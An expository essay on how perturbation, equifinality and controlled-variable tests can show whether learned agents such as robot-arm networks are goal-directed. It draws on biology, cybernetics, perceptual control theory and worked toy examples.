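# Perturbation and equifinality tests for goal-directedness in learned agents

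## What the tests look for and which systems they must tell apart

Perturbation and equifinality tests check whether an agent's behaviour has a goal. The tester disturbs the agent, starts it from an unusual place, or takes away its usual way of getting a result, and watches whether the result still comes about. Biologists ran such tests on beetles and starfish long before anyone could run them on learned agents. Learned agents are neural networks that act in a simulated or physical world and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

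Suppose such a network controls a robot arm that puts a cup on a coaster. Halfway through, the tester knocks the cup ten centimetres to the left, and the arm follows it, picks it up and sets it on the coaster. The network might continuously track the distance between the cup and the coaster and choose movements that reduce it. Or it might have learned from thousands of recordings of people moving cups to predict the images and movements that come next. Because people in the recordings sometimes fumbled a cup and recovered it, this network predicts a recovery after the knock, and the motors carry out the predicted movements. Both networks pass the test, but only the first contains a target for the cup. The main question about the method is whether any test of this kind can tell them apart.

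### Three criteria

The *outcome* is the state of the world, or of the agent's own input, that the tester suspects the agent of bringing about. For the arm, it is the cup being on the coaster. A *perturbation* is a change that the tester imposes on the agent's state, surroundings, inputs or actions.

An agent shows *persistence* when it compensates for disturbances and so still reaches or maintains the outcome. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, counts something as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated. A tap that leaves the cup within the arm's original sweep therefore doesn't test persistence. The tester has to know, or find out with a control run, that an arm replaying its old movements would have missed the cup.

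*Equifinality*, a term from systems theory, means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Some philosophers call it plasticity. An equifinal arm still gets the cup to the coaster when the cup starts on the far side of the table or a box blocks the arm's usual path.

*Changed means* is a perturbation that alters what the agent's actions do. The tester might swap two motor connections, so that the command for left now moves the arm right. An agent that keeps issuing the old commands will carry the cup away from the coaster, so the tester looks for a change in the commands.

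In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) defined numerical scores for persistence and plasticity. The persistence score is how much more likely an entity is to move towards the goal than away from it after a perturbation, corrected for chance. The plasticity score measures how much longer the path gets as the starting distance grows, compared with an entity that heads straight for the goal. They applied both scores to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They deliberately set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

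They also remark that their measure does not depend on the nature of the perturbation, so persistence amounts to a tendency to head for the goal from any point. This is reasonable for a system without memory, which behaves the same whether it is pushed to a point or started there. A network that keeps a record of its recent inputs and actions may behave quite differently in the two cases, so there is reason to test learned agents both ways.

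### How the criteria came about

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), the abridged reissue of a chapter from 1945, gave five marks of goal-directed activity:

1. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism does not reach the goal, action usually goes on.
3. The action may vary: other methods replace one that fails, or make up for one that is weak.
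4. Organisms reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, and the end-state is more constant than the method.
5. Conditions limit the activity without determining it.

All three criteria are recognisable in the list. Russell's best example of changed means is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball backwards with its long hind legs. If it loses one hind leg, the ball veers to that side, and the beetle corrects the course with the stump and the middle leg. Without any hind or middle legs, it still pushes the ball with the stumps and the end of its abdomen, and even digs its usual burrow. But if it loses only its front legs, it is helpless. An experimenter who removed only the front legs would wrongly conclude that the beetle cannot adapt.

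On Russell's account, action ends when the goal is reached, so an experimenter can also test for a goal by supplying the outcome without the animal having to act. A beetle struggling on its back stops as soon as it has something to cling to. Mammals that lose blood make new red cells until the count is normal, and those with surplus blood destroy the excess. If the experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly transfuses the same amount back, neither process starts. Russell was cautious about inferring goals from repetition alone. A pair of sparrows rebuilt their nest in the roof gutter every time someone cleared it away, and he took such cases to show that persistence can be stereotyped and insensitive to circumstances.

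According to the encyclopedia entry *Russell, Edward Stuart* (2024), Russell accepted that organisms obey physics and chemistry but denied that these could fully account for their organised activity. Two years before his book appeared, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow had argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines have purposes too, giving the target-seeking torpedo as an example. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

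They proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. The margin of error between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise go past it. They contrasted this with a snake striking at a frog, where the strike is too fast for a signal from the eye to reach the muscles and change the movement. A system with feedback can still fail to reach its goal. A light-seeking machine that overshoots may swing back harder, overshoot further and miss altogether, much as some patients with cerebellar disease spill a glass of water while bringing it to the mouth. Goals that a system never reaches later became a persistent problem for definitions of this kind.

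The 1943 essay uses a behaviouristic method, which examines an object's outputs and their relation to its inputs and leaves out its internal organisation. Yet control by a margin of error sounds very much like a claim about internal organisation, and the tests have the same tension. Commentators still classify the essay differently. Tugby groups it with analyses based on patterns of behaviour, while Lee and McShea group it with those based on mechanism.

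In 1953 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite defined goal-directedness by a pattern of behaviour, which he called plasticity. Ernest Nagel, in works of 1961 and 1979, added persistence. Tugby states the basic form of the resulting theory: a system is goal-directed if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. A falcon qualifies because it heads for its prey from anywhere in the field (plasticity) and adjusts its flight when the prey moves (persistence), and a heat-seeking missile qualifies for the same reason. The definition doesn't refer to purpose, intention or the system's origin, so a weapon can have a goal that its designer never intended. This makes the definition fairly well suited to learned agents, since any goals they have may not match what their trainers intended.

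The definition also includes systems that are not goal-directed, such as a ball in a bowl, which always rolls back to the bottom, whichever side it is pushed up. Nagel excluded the ball by adding a requirement about the system's internal structure. As Lee and McShea summarise him, a goal-directed system has several parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation, and the ball has no such parts. Because the theory is then no longer about behaviour alone, a tester who can observe only behaviour must exclude the ball some other way.

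### A cart and five ways to move it

A small example makes the rival systems easier to compare. A cart stands on a line at position x. At each step it moves by an amount u, so its next position is x + u. A controller sets

u = 0.5(10 − x)

From 0, the cart moves to 5, then to 7.5, 8.75, 9.375 and on towards 10, halving the remaining distance each time. The number 10 is the *reference value*, the target with which the controller compares its input. The difference 10 − x is the *error signal*. The cart and controller together form a *closed loop*, in which each move changes the position the controller senses next, which in turn changes the next move.

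An *error-correcting controller*, or controller for short, is a system in which an error signal drives actions that reduce the error signal. How well this works depends on the multiplier. If the multiplier is k instead of 0.5, each step multiplies the difference by (1 − k). The cart settles at 10 for any k between 0 and 2, but it overshoots on the way if k is between 1 and 2. With k = 2.5, it goes from 0 to 25, then to −12.5, then to 43.75, which is the runaway swinging that Rosenblueth and colleagues described.

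A *script*, meaning a fixed sequence of actions that plays out whatever happens, could also take the cart from 0 to 10 through exactly the same positions. A cart that replays the stored moves 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on makes the same journey without sensing anything. The snake's strike, once under way, is also a script.

A *passive attractor* is a state to which a system returns because of its physics or dynamics, without sensing, like the bottom of the bowl. If the cart is attached to a well-damped spring that rests at 10, the right stiffness will halve the cart's distance from 10 in each interval. The cart then follows the same equation as it does under the controller, although nothing in it measures position. A learned agent's body can also produce this kind of recovery. For example, a walking robot with a heavy base may right itself after a shove even with its motors switched off, without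 any contribution from its network.

A *habit* links a situation to an action that worked there in the past. For the cart, a habit is a table: at 0 move 5, at 5 move 2.5, at 7.5 move 1.25. Unlike a script, the table uses the present position, so it can correct for some disturbances. Researchers on animal behaviour distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by how the animal's knowledge is organised. Butlin, Long and colleagues explain in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a goal-directed animal can learn the value of an outcome independently of learning which actions lead to it, and combines the two when it chooses. The table has no separate entry for the outcome. By this stricter standard the cart's controller is not goal-directed either, because it holds a reference value but has no information about what its moves do. If the tester reverses the motor, the unmodified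 formula drives the cart away from 10.

The rival hardest to distinguish from a goal-directed system is the *symmetric sensorimotor model*, which predicts sensations and actions in the same way and treats no variable as a target. A model trained on recordings of the controlled cart, such as "position 0, move 5, position 5, move 2.5", learns to continue such strings. When it controls a cart, the cart approaches 10 because the carts in the recordings did. The model predicts the next move, the motor carries it out, and the model then predicts the next position with the same weights.

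This model's response to a disturbance depends on which rule it learned. "Each move is half the distance to 10" and "each move is half the previous move" both fit the recordings perfectly, but the second rule ignores position after the first step. Adding undisturbed recordings from other starting points does not help much, because the halving rule holds in all of them and only the first move reveals the starting point. When someone pushes the cart, a model that learned the halving rule behaves like a script, while one that learned the distance rule compensates just as the controller does. It is then hard to say what still distinguishes that model from the controller.

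Inspecting the wiring doesn't settle the matter quickly either. Multiplied out, the controller's formula is u = 5 − 0.5x. A network with a single unit, whose weight is −0.5 and whose bias (a constant that the unit adds) is 5, computes this. The target of 10 is present as the bias divided by the size of the weight, and the unit's output is half the error signal, even though the network doesn't store the number 10 and no part of it subtracts x from 10. In a large network, such a comparison may be spread across thousands of weights, so the lack of a visible part that makes it is no evidence that the network compares nothing.

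Conversely, a habit table with an entry for every position gives the same moves as the formula, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. In practice, training never visits every position, so tables have gaps, and a tester who tries unvisited positions has a fair chance of finding a gap.

### Three things called error

People who argue about whether a network "corrects errors" often mean different quantities by "error". The *error signal* is the difference between the reference value and the input in the running system. For the cart it is 10 − x, and it changes at every step. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this quantity the "margin of error".

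The *training loss* is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network's weights. For a network that imitates recordings, it might be the squared difference between the network's proposed move and the recorded move, averaged over the recordings. A perfect imitator has a loss of zero even while the cart stands at 0, ten units short of where it is heading. After training, nobody needs to compute the loss again. The fact that an optimiser reduced an error to build the network does not show that the network itself now reduces an error.

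A *prediction error* is the difference between what a system predicted it would sense and what it actually senses. If the cart is at 5 and about to move 2.5, a system that knows how the cart works predicts that it will end up at 7.5. If nothing interferes, the prediction error is 0, but the error signal is still 2.5. If a gust carries the cart to 10 instead, the prediction error is 2.5 and the error signal is 0.

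Some systems may use both prediction errors and differences from a goal state. Butlin and colleagues note that an agent guiding a limb could adjust a movement in progress when the expected position differs from what the senses report, or when it differs from an internal representation of the goal state. Active inference, a theory on which perception and action both reduce prediction error, combines the two by design. A shove usually produces both at once, so a network unit that becomes active afterwards could be carrying either signal.

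### The bearing on moral status

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that people who believe an AI system is conscious may then treat it as a moral patient, a being whose interests count. Butlin and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, and hold that a system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness. Their agency indicator is learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals, especially when this involves responding flexibly to competing goals. Their embodiment indicator is modelling how outputs affect inputs, including some systematic effects, and using that model in perception or control. A controller that learned its target is evidence for agency. A symmetric sensorimotor model is evidence for embodiment because it predicts how its movements will change its input,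 but it may have no goal. A tester who infers a goal from the arm's recovery of the cup could therefore credit the arm with agency when the evidence supports only embodiment. Butlin and colleagues think systems that meet the embodiment indicator are likely, but not guaranteed, to meet the agency indicator too.

Neither indicator is equivalent to passing a perturbation test. "Feedback" in the agency indicator means feedback from which the system learns, such as reward, whereas the negative feedback described in 1943 acts while the system runs. A thermostat has this second kind of feedback but doesn't learn, and Butlin and colleagues want a notion of agency that excludes thermostats. They count AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an agent without a body, even though it used a model of what its moves would lead to, but a system that steers a virtual avatar can count as embodied. They also warn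 that we may know a recurrent network learned by reinforcement to control a virtual body without knowing whether it relies on a model of what its outputs do. To find out, researchers would have to examine the information in its hidden layers.

Newer lists keep agency and embodiment apart, but they disagree about what agency requires. A 2025 follow-up to the Butlin report again derives its indicators from how a system processes information. Klein, a co-author, argues in *Are animals and AI conscious?* that surface behaviour can deceive and that how a system produces its behaviour is what counts. The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives agency and embodiment separate entries, and reports the judgement that systems controlling robots or avatars are still weak or uncertain candidates for the kind of embodiment animals have. Chandaria and colleagues set a much stricter standard,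 which they call "embodied agency". A system's sense of its own condition must drive its actions, and those actions must serve to keep the system going. They treat the coupling of sensing with movement, and mastery of the regularities that link the two, as further indicators. They offer embodied agency as a demanding benchmark, not a necessary condition. A controller that holds a cart at 10 falls far short of it because the controller has nothing at stake.

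*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses a much weaker criterion. For one of its 206 indicators, coherent goal-directed behaviour, experts are asked whether the system shows complex behaviour that "can be interpreted as" helping it to pursue a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues used nearly the same words in 1943, conceded that the wording was vague, and then required negative feedback as well. Without a further requirement of this kind, an arm that only predicts how people recover a fumbled cup would satisfy the indicator.

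## Identifying the outcome the agent may be holding

A perturbation test starts from a guess about the outcome the agent is bringing about, because that guess determines what counts as making up for the disturbance. Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a cup on a coaster that stayed in one place throughout training. If the tester knocks the cup aside and the arm puts it back, the cup is on the coaster again, but it is also at the same spot on the table and in the same part of the camera image. The recovery is equally good evidence for each of these outcomes. The tester therefore needs a list of alternatives to the favoured guess, and a disturbance for which the guess and its alternatives predict different results.

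### A cat at an empty mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related difficulty for theories such as Braithwaite's, which ascribe a goal to a system because observers have seen similar systems reach it. In his example, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but it would crouch the same way if it were waiting for a bird, and it catches nothing that would show which. A machine that overshoots its target every time poses the same problem, since it never reaches anything an observer could name as its goal.

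The obvious fix is to identify the cat's goal from what it would do. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased and caught it, so its goal is to catch a mouse. Tugby thinks some version of this idea offers the best chance of defining goals by behaviour alone, but the versions he examines either have counterexamples or become empty.

Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would then lose interest in the mouse. The cat is waiting for a mouse now, yet it would not catch one. A defender can add that the cat's psychology must stay the same until the chase is over. This answers the salmon case, but not the case of a bird of prey that sets out to kill and systematically only wounds. Everything this bird does or would do suggests that its goal is to wound. Scheffler's cat also raises the opposite problem of too many goals, because it would go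 after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is not crouching there for cream.

The defender might then require that no obstacle gets in the way, but a full list of possible obstacles would be endless. If "obstacle" means anything that prevents the outcome, the definition only means that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is trivially true. Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition could work. He suggests taking seriously the view that goal-directedness is a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than just being the fact that the system would do it.

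A tester doesn't need a definition that covers every case, but can easily make a hypothesis untestable by adding an open-ended exception. "The arm puts the cup on the coaster unless something prevents it" survives any result, because the tester can blame each failure on an obstacle. A usable hypothesis fixes the conditions in advance: the arm will return the cup to the coaster after any knock of up to 20 centimetres, provided that the cup stays upright and in view.

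Unlike a cat, a network can be copied and restarted from the same state, so the tester can run the hypothetical cases with a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream. But if the agent chases whatever appears, this shows only what it is ready to pursue, not what it was doing beforehand. To find that out, the tester can disturb something the agent may already be holding steady.

### The test for the controlled variable

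William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, built a test on this idea. His theory holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive at reference values set inside them. The test that Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, described is a search for the variable that an organism keeps in this way. He called it the controlled quantity, and later researchers call it the controlled variable. The test goes as follows:

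1. Propose a variable that the agent may be holding and that its actions can affect.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing resisted.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable really moves.
4. Compare the two. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the agent is not controlling it. If it moves much less, keep the proposal for now.
5. Revise the proposal, or try other disturbances, until everything that ought to move the variable has little effect on it.
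6. Check that the agent has to sense the variable in order to hold it.

In *You Say You Had a Revolution* (2009), the psychologist Richard Marken suggests that a beaver building a dam might be trying to silence the sound of running water. To test this, an experimenter plays the sound through a loudspeaker near the beaver. If the noise that reaches the beaver goes up and stays up, the beaver is not controlling it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise is gone, it may be controlling the noise. When Marken wrote, nobody had systematically tested this on beavers, though observations suggested that they might control the noise.

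Evidence that an agent is controlling a variable comes from the variable moving less than a disturbance alone would move it. A change in the agent's behaviour is not enough to identify the variable. Warming the air around a thermostat makes the furnace respond, but Marken points out that a device controlling humidity would respond too.

A test that considers only one candidate outcome can leave others open. Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, trained 14 honeybees to feed from a drop of sugar solution on an orange disc, then used a fan to blow wind across the landing site from three positions in turn. Thirteen bees landed on every trial, and the other never landed once the fan was on. Jones and colleagues proposed that each bee controls its distance from the food, with a reference value of zero. The landings are good evidence of persistence, but a bee that kept enlarging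 the disc's image in its eye would also have landed. One way to start separating distance from image size would have been to enlarge the disc between trials.

### Putting a number on resistance

Powers's measure compares variances, the variance of a quantity being its average squared deviation from its mean. Suppose a person uses a hand control to move a cursor on a screen while a computer adds a disturbance, so that

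cursor = hand + disturbance

During a run, the disturbance has a variance of 100 and the hand position a variance of 95. If the two vary independently, the cursor's variance should be their sum, 195. The tester observes a variance of 5, which is 1/39 of that.

Powers's collection *Living Control Systems* (1989), which reprints the 1978 paper, gives the stability measure as

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

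For the cursor, S = 1 − √39, or about −5.2. A value of 0 means the variable moves as much as it would if the influences on it were independent. Negative values mean the agent's behaviour stabilises the variable, and positive values mean it increases the variation. Powers typically found values between −4 and −9 for a cursor that someone was holding still, so the variance was 25 to 100 times smaller than expected.

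Marken's online demonstration *Nature of Control* (2014) uses a different measure with nearly the same name. It divides the expected variation by the observed variation, where the expected variation is what would occur if the person did nothing. With the variances above, this gives 100/5 = 20. A value of 1 means no control, and a large positive value means good control.

The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the same hand control also moves a second cursor, which has its own independent disturbance of variance 100. While the person holds the first cursor still, their hand movements raise the second cursor's variance to 195. Powers's measure gives S = 0 for the second cursor, which correctly indicates no control. The do-nothing ratio is 100/195, or about 0.5, as if the person were working against the second cursor. A robot arm moves many things as side effects, so the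 baseline should include the agent's actual movements.

The prediction also has to account for physical effects such as friction or the pull of a spring, which can make a cup move less than expected even with the arm switched off. Running the same disturbance with the motors off gives a more accurate baseline. Powers's last step also helps distinguish control from passive attractors such as springs, which keep working when the object is hidden from view. When he used a strip of cardboard to cover the cursor that a person was controlling, the person lost control of it, whereas covering the other cursors made no difference.

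### What tracking experiments found

In Powers's experiments, a practised subject used a handle to move a cursor while a computer added a smoothed random disturbance to the cursor's position. The subject could see the cursor but not the disturbance. A typical run lasted a minute. When asked to keep the cursor level with a row of dots, subjects kept it there to within about 2% of the full range. They did equally well when they chose the position themselves, which Powers took to show that the subject, not the apparatus, sets the reference value.

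He then put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all of them at once, two in one direction and two in the other, and the subject chose one to hold still. The chosen cursor stayed put while the other three wandered. The variances used above give a good idea of what a tester should see in such an experiment:

| | Cursor the person holds | Cursor the person ignores |
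|---|---|---|
| Expected variance | 195 | 195 |
| Observed variance | 5 | 195 |
| S | −5.2 | 0 |
| Correlation of hand with this cursor's disturbance | −0.97 | 0 |
| Correlation of cursor with its own disturbance | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of hand with cursor | 0 | 0.70 |

The last row is surprising because the person guides the hand by watching the held cursor, but the hand's position correlates strongly with a cursor the person ignores and not at all with the held one. Powers found the same pattern. The handle's correlation with the invisible disturbance was normally stronger than .99, while its correlation with the held cursor was normally below .1. For cursors that nobody was controlling, the correlations ranged from 0 to .8. Anyone who used these correlations to find the input with the most influence on the hand would have picked the wrong cursor.

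The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. A cursor variance of 5 therefore requires a covariance of −95 between hand and disturbance. The covariance between hand and cursor is the hand's own variance plus its covariance with the disturbance, 95 − 95, which is zero.

This can happen because the hand's position builds up from many small corrections. Powers's data suggested that the subject moves the handle at a speed proportional to the error. If so, the cursor's position determines the hand's next movement rather than its current position. Over a long run, the hand passes through each position in both directions, so the errors there roughly cancel out.

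The correlation therefore depends heavily on what the tester counts as the action. In the cart example, each move is half the remaining distance to 10, so the moves have a correlation of −1 with the cart's position. The sum of all the moves so far corresponds to the hand's position, and under a varying disturbance it correlates only weakly with the cart's position. Many robot networks output velocities or small displacements, and for these a weak correlation between input and output is not a sign of control.

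Marken's online demonstration *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (2014) presents the same disturbance twice. The mouse movements in the two runs typically correlate at about .99, while the cursor movements correlate near zero and rarely above .3. People who shut their eyes and try to repeat their mouse movements from memory lose the target, so a memorized sequence does not explain why the mouse movements match. The cursor movements differ because people are slightly unsteady. A network without randomness, tested in a simulator without randomness, would produce identical cursor movements if it started from the same state, so the tester would have to add some noise to see the low cursor correlation.

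Correlations can also identify the variable directly. In Marken's demonstration *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, one mouse moves three cartoon characters, each with its own disturbance, and the user steers one of them on purpose. The program identifies that character as the one whose movements correlate least with its disturbance. This works because a held variable correlates less with its disturbance than an ignored one does, as in the table, where the correlation is 0.22 for the held cursor and 0.72 for the ignored one.

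These methods identify the variable but give little information about how the agent holds it. When Powers made the link between handle and cursor nonlinear, the relation between disturbance and handle changed to match, and most subjects noticed nothing. Under good control, the action must cancel the disturbance, and which action does so depends on the link between action and variable. Powers called this a behavioural illusion, because the relation between stimulus and response seems to describe the organism but actually describes its surroundings. For the same reason, a controller and a symmetric sensorimotor model that has learned to compensate will show almost the same responses to the disturbance, and almost the same values of S, if both hold the cursor well.

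### When the first proposal is nearly right

Powers also asked subjects to hold steady some aspect of the four-cursor display other than the position of a single cursor. Most were baffled at first, then found that they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. The two level cursors still moved up and down, but together.

Testing those cursors one at a time would give an intermediate result. If each disturbance has a variance of 100, a person who keeps the two cursors perfectly level moves the handle with a variance of 50. Each cursor then has an expected variance of 150 but an observed variance of only 50, so S is about −0.7. A well-held cursor gives an S of −4 or lower, but over a long run −0.7 is still clearly different from zero. Such partial resistance suggests that the agent is holding something related to the proposed variable. If the tester instead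 proposes the difference between the two cursors, the observed variance is almost zero. For a robot, it may likewise be better to propose the distance between cup and coaster than the position of either.

Sometimes two candidates move together so closely that the tester cannot tell from the agent's resistance which one it is controlling. Marken has used computer models in such cases. In one experiment, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target off to one side. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, or the angle of the line joining the two. Moving the cursor further to the side changes the angle but not the vertical distance, but the mouse only moved the cursor up and down. The participants therefore could not undo the sideways shift, so the tester could not simply look for compensation.

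Marken therefore built one model that controls distance and another that controls angle, and compared both with the participants at five sideways separations. As the separation grows, a given vertical gap makes a smaller angle, so the angle model corrects it more weakly. The participants also tracked less accurately at wider separations. The angle model accounted for 99% of the variation in their accuracy across separations, and the distance model for 51%. The distance model could match their accuracy if it ignored gaps below a threshold fitted to each separation. Even then, it followed the detailed cursor movements less well than an angle model with some added noise. The result is modest because there were only two participants, but the method works well for networks, which can repeat the task thousands of times.

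### Control blindness

Watching an agent is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of two hands drawing on a whiteboard. Each hand holds a pen inside one loop of a rubber band with a knot in the middle. The person on the right moves freely, while the person on the left has been told to keep the knot over a dot. To do this, the person on the left has to counter every pull from the right with a roughly equal and opposite pull, so the left pen leaves an elaborate drawing. The viewers weren't told the instruction and had to say what it was.

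In the first study, none of the hundred or so visitors to university open days gave the right answer. In a second study, online, the introduction to the video mentioned the knot, and 26 of the 203 people new to the demonstration got it right. Wrong answers included drawing a map of Crete, drawing two kangaroos boxing, copying the other person, and doing the opposite of what the other person did.

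In a third study, Willett and colleagues asked 40 people to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the left-hand pen. Five of the knot watchers and four of the pen watchers answered correctly. The researchers concluded that inattention did not explain the wrong answers. That may be too strong, since the knot watchers reported looking at the pen almost as much as at the knot. But when shown the right answer, 139 of the 203 online viewers rated it highly believable. They had mainly failed to think of it, so testers of learned agents have good reason to list many candidates before looking at any recordings.

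To show that the drawing was a side effect, the researchers built a model whose only target was the position of the knot. Its pen movements correlated at .98 with the real ones, although it had no information about the other pen. The model's typical deviation was 7% of the range of movement when the target, or reference value, was exactly on the dot, but 3% when it was slightly off the dot. The researchers attribute the offset to parallax, because the knot looked centred from where the person stood when it was not.

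However, a good fit does not rule out every other explanation. If the two halves of the band stretch equally, the knot stays still exactly when the pens make opposite movements, so a model that mirrored the other pen would have produced nearly the same drawing. The researchers knew which explanation was right because they knew what instruction the person had received. A tester without that knowledge could fit a stiffer loop on one side. An agent holding the knot still would then have to make movements of a different size from the other person's, whereas a mirroring agent would let the knot drift.

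### Choosing candidates for a learned agent

The coaster that never moved during training presents the same problem as the two equal halves of the rubber band, and the tester can solve it the same way. If the tester moves the coaster 15 centimetres, an arm that controls the distance between cup and coaster will put the cup in the new place. An arm that returns the cup to a fixed spot on the table will put it where it did before, and so will an arm that returns the cup to a fixed part of the camera image. Shifting the camera separates these two, because it changes where only the second one puts the cup. If the cup ends up beside the coaster, the arm may still have a goal but be holding a different outcome from the one the tester had in mind. The tester can check this with a new round of disturbances.

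Assuming the reference value is unwise for similar reasons. Powers measured it at the start of each run, before switching on the disturbance, because subjects did not always hold the cursor where he had intended. An arm that always sets the cup down three centimetres left of the coaster's centre would score badly on average distance from the coaster, but its S could still be strongly negative.

The disturbance should also be hard to predict. Powers first used regular waves, but switched to random disturbances that never repeated between runs after a critic suggested that subjects were memorising the waves. He thought the objection far-fetched for people, but it is serious for a network with memory, which may have learned to anticipate regular patterns during training.

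Finally, the list should include a variable that the agent has no reason to control, such as the position of a spoon at the edge of the table. The tester disturbs both the spoon and the cup and calculates S for each. If the spoon appears to resist even though the arm never touches it, the prediction is wrong, perhaps because it left out friction. If the arm puts the spoon back, the proposal that the agent controls only the cup is too narrow. The agent might instead be acting to make the whole scene resemble its training recordings.

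## Displacing the agent briefly

Once the tester has a candidate outcome, the simplest disturbance is to move the agent away from it, let go and see whether the agent comes back. After a brief push, the agent only has to undo the displacement, whereas it would have to keep working against a sustained load. A return rules out a scripted sequence of movements, but it does not show that the agent sensed the push. Monkeys with no feeling in their arms still reached a target after experimenters moved the arm. Researchers have long disputed how the monkeys did this, and the answer affects what a tester can conclude about a network.

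### Running the test

The tester should vary when the push happens. Pushing the agent after it has settled tests whether it maintains the outcome, and pushing it while it is still on its way tests whether it corrects a movement in progress. A push just before the movement starts is also useful, because an agent that has already planned the movement from its old position will miss by the distance it was pushed.

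The push should be short compared with the time the agent needs to recover. In a simulator, the tester can either push the agent with a short force or instantly place it somewhere else. A push produces a plausible series of inputs, but an instant move produces an impossible jump, so a network with memory may fail after the move even though it recovers well from pushes.

The smallest push should be just large enough that replaying the old commands would miss the goal. The tester then increases the push in steps until the agent no longer recovers, noting where the displacements exceed any in the training data. Pushes should come at random times and only in some runs. If the network has memory, its response to a second push may differ from its response to the first, so each push should be tested on a fresh copy of the agent.

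Four runs from the same saved state make a complete set:

1. The agent acts without any push.
2. The agent acts and the tester pushes it.
3. The tester pushes it in the same way while the motors replay the commands from the first run.
4. The tester pushes it with the motors off.

The replay is easy to forget, but it is often the most informative condition. If the agent returns during the replay, its body or its motors brought it back, because the replayed commands did not depend on the push.

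In each run the tester records the final error, the time to return and the path. The final error is the distance between where the agent ends up and where it ends up without a push, so the tester doesn't have to assume a target. The time to return is how long the agent takes to get back within the normal spread of the undisturbed runs and stay there, so briefly passing through that range does not count. The path shows overshoots and detours that the other two measurements miss.

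### Moving the cart to 4 and to 16

Suppose the cart has settled at 10 and the tester moves it to 4. The controller takes it to 7, 8.5 and 9.25, and a damped spring of equal stiffness does the same. A cart driven by a script stays at 4, because the script has already finished its moves.

Three hypothetical networks learned by copying the controller's moves at positions between 0 and 10. Network A learned the controller's formula, u = 0.5(10 − x). Network B learned the same formula but never outputs a negative move, so its output is zero beyond 10. Network C always moves the cart to the right by half its distance from 10. All three reproduce every training example exactly and bring the cart back from 4, but they differ when the tester moves the cart to 16.

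| System | Next positions from 4 | Next positions from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 7, 8.5, 9.25 | 13, 11.5, 10.75 |
| Spring | 7, 8.5, 9.25 | 13, 11.5, 10.75 |
| Script | 4, 4, 4 | 16, 16, 16 |
| Network A | 7, 8.5, 9.25 | 13, 11.5, 10.75 |
| Network B | 7, 8.5, 9.25 | 16, 16, 16 |
| Network C | 7, 8.5, 9.25 | 19, 23.5, 30.25 |

The tester therefore has to displace the agent beyond its training range. Returning from 16 is much better evidence than returning from 4, but it still doesn't distinguish between the controller, the spring and Network A. The replay run distinguishes the spring from the other two. Nothing the tester does to the cart will distinguish Network A from the controller, since they compute the same formula.

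A symmetric sensorimotor model that learned the distance rule from the same recordings also returns from 4, but the recordings do not determine what it does at 16.

The time an agent takes to return is also a clue to how it recovers. If "back" means within 0.5 of position 10, the controller needs four steps from position 4 and five from −2, because doubling the displacement adds one step. A network that has learned a fixed recovery routine, perhaps from recordings of people fumbling, might take about the same time from any distance.

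### Monkeys without feeling in the arm

In the late 1970s, the neuroscientists Polit and Bizzi trained three rhesus monkeys to point at a target with the hand and forearm and hold the position for about a second to earn a reward. The monkeys could not see the arm. When the experimenters unexpectedly displaced the forearm just before a movement began, it still went accurately to the target. The same happened after they cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the arms into the spinal cord (deafferentation).

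A monkey that can neither see nor feel its arm has no obvious way to know that someone has moved it. If the target is 40 degrees away and the experimenter shifts the forearm 15 degrees towards it, a stored command to turn by 40 degrees would carry the arm 15 degrees too far. The monkeys did not overshoot in this way, although they could hardly have been measuring the remaining distance.

Polit and Bizzi concluded that the motor commands set an equilibrium point between opposing muscles. Muscles behave somewhat like springs. The flexor, which bends the elbow, pulls harder when the arm is straight, and the extensor, which straightens it, pulls harder when the arm is bent. In a simplified elbow that bends from 0 to 100 degrees, let the flexor's turning force be A(100 − θ) and the extensor's Bθ. Here θ is the angle of the elbow, and A and B are the strengths with which the nervous system activates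 the two muscles. The forces balance at

θ = 100A / (A + B)

With A = 3 and B = 1, the elbow comes to rest at 75 degrees. With A = 6 and B = 2, it rests at the same angle but is twice as stiff. At any other angle, the net force is (A + B)(75 − θ), which has the same form as the cart controller's formula. But no nerve cell has to compute 75 − θ, because the difference arises in the muscles.

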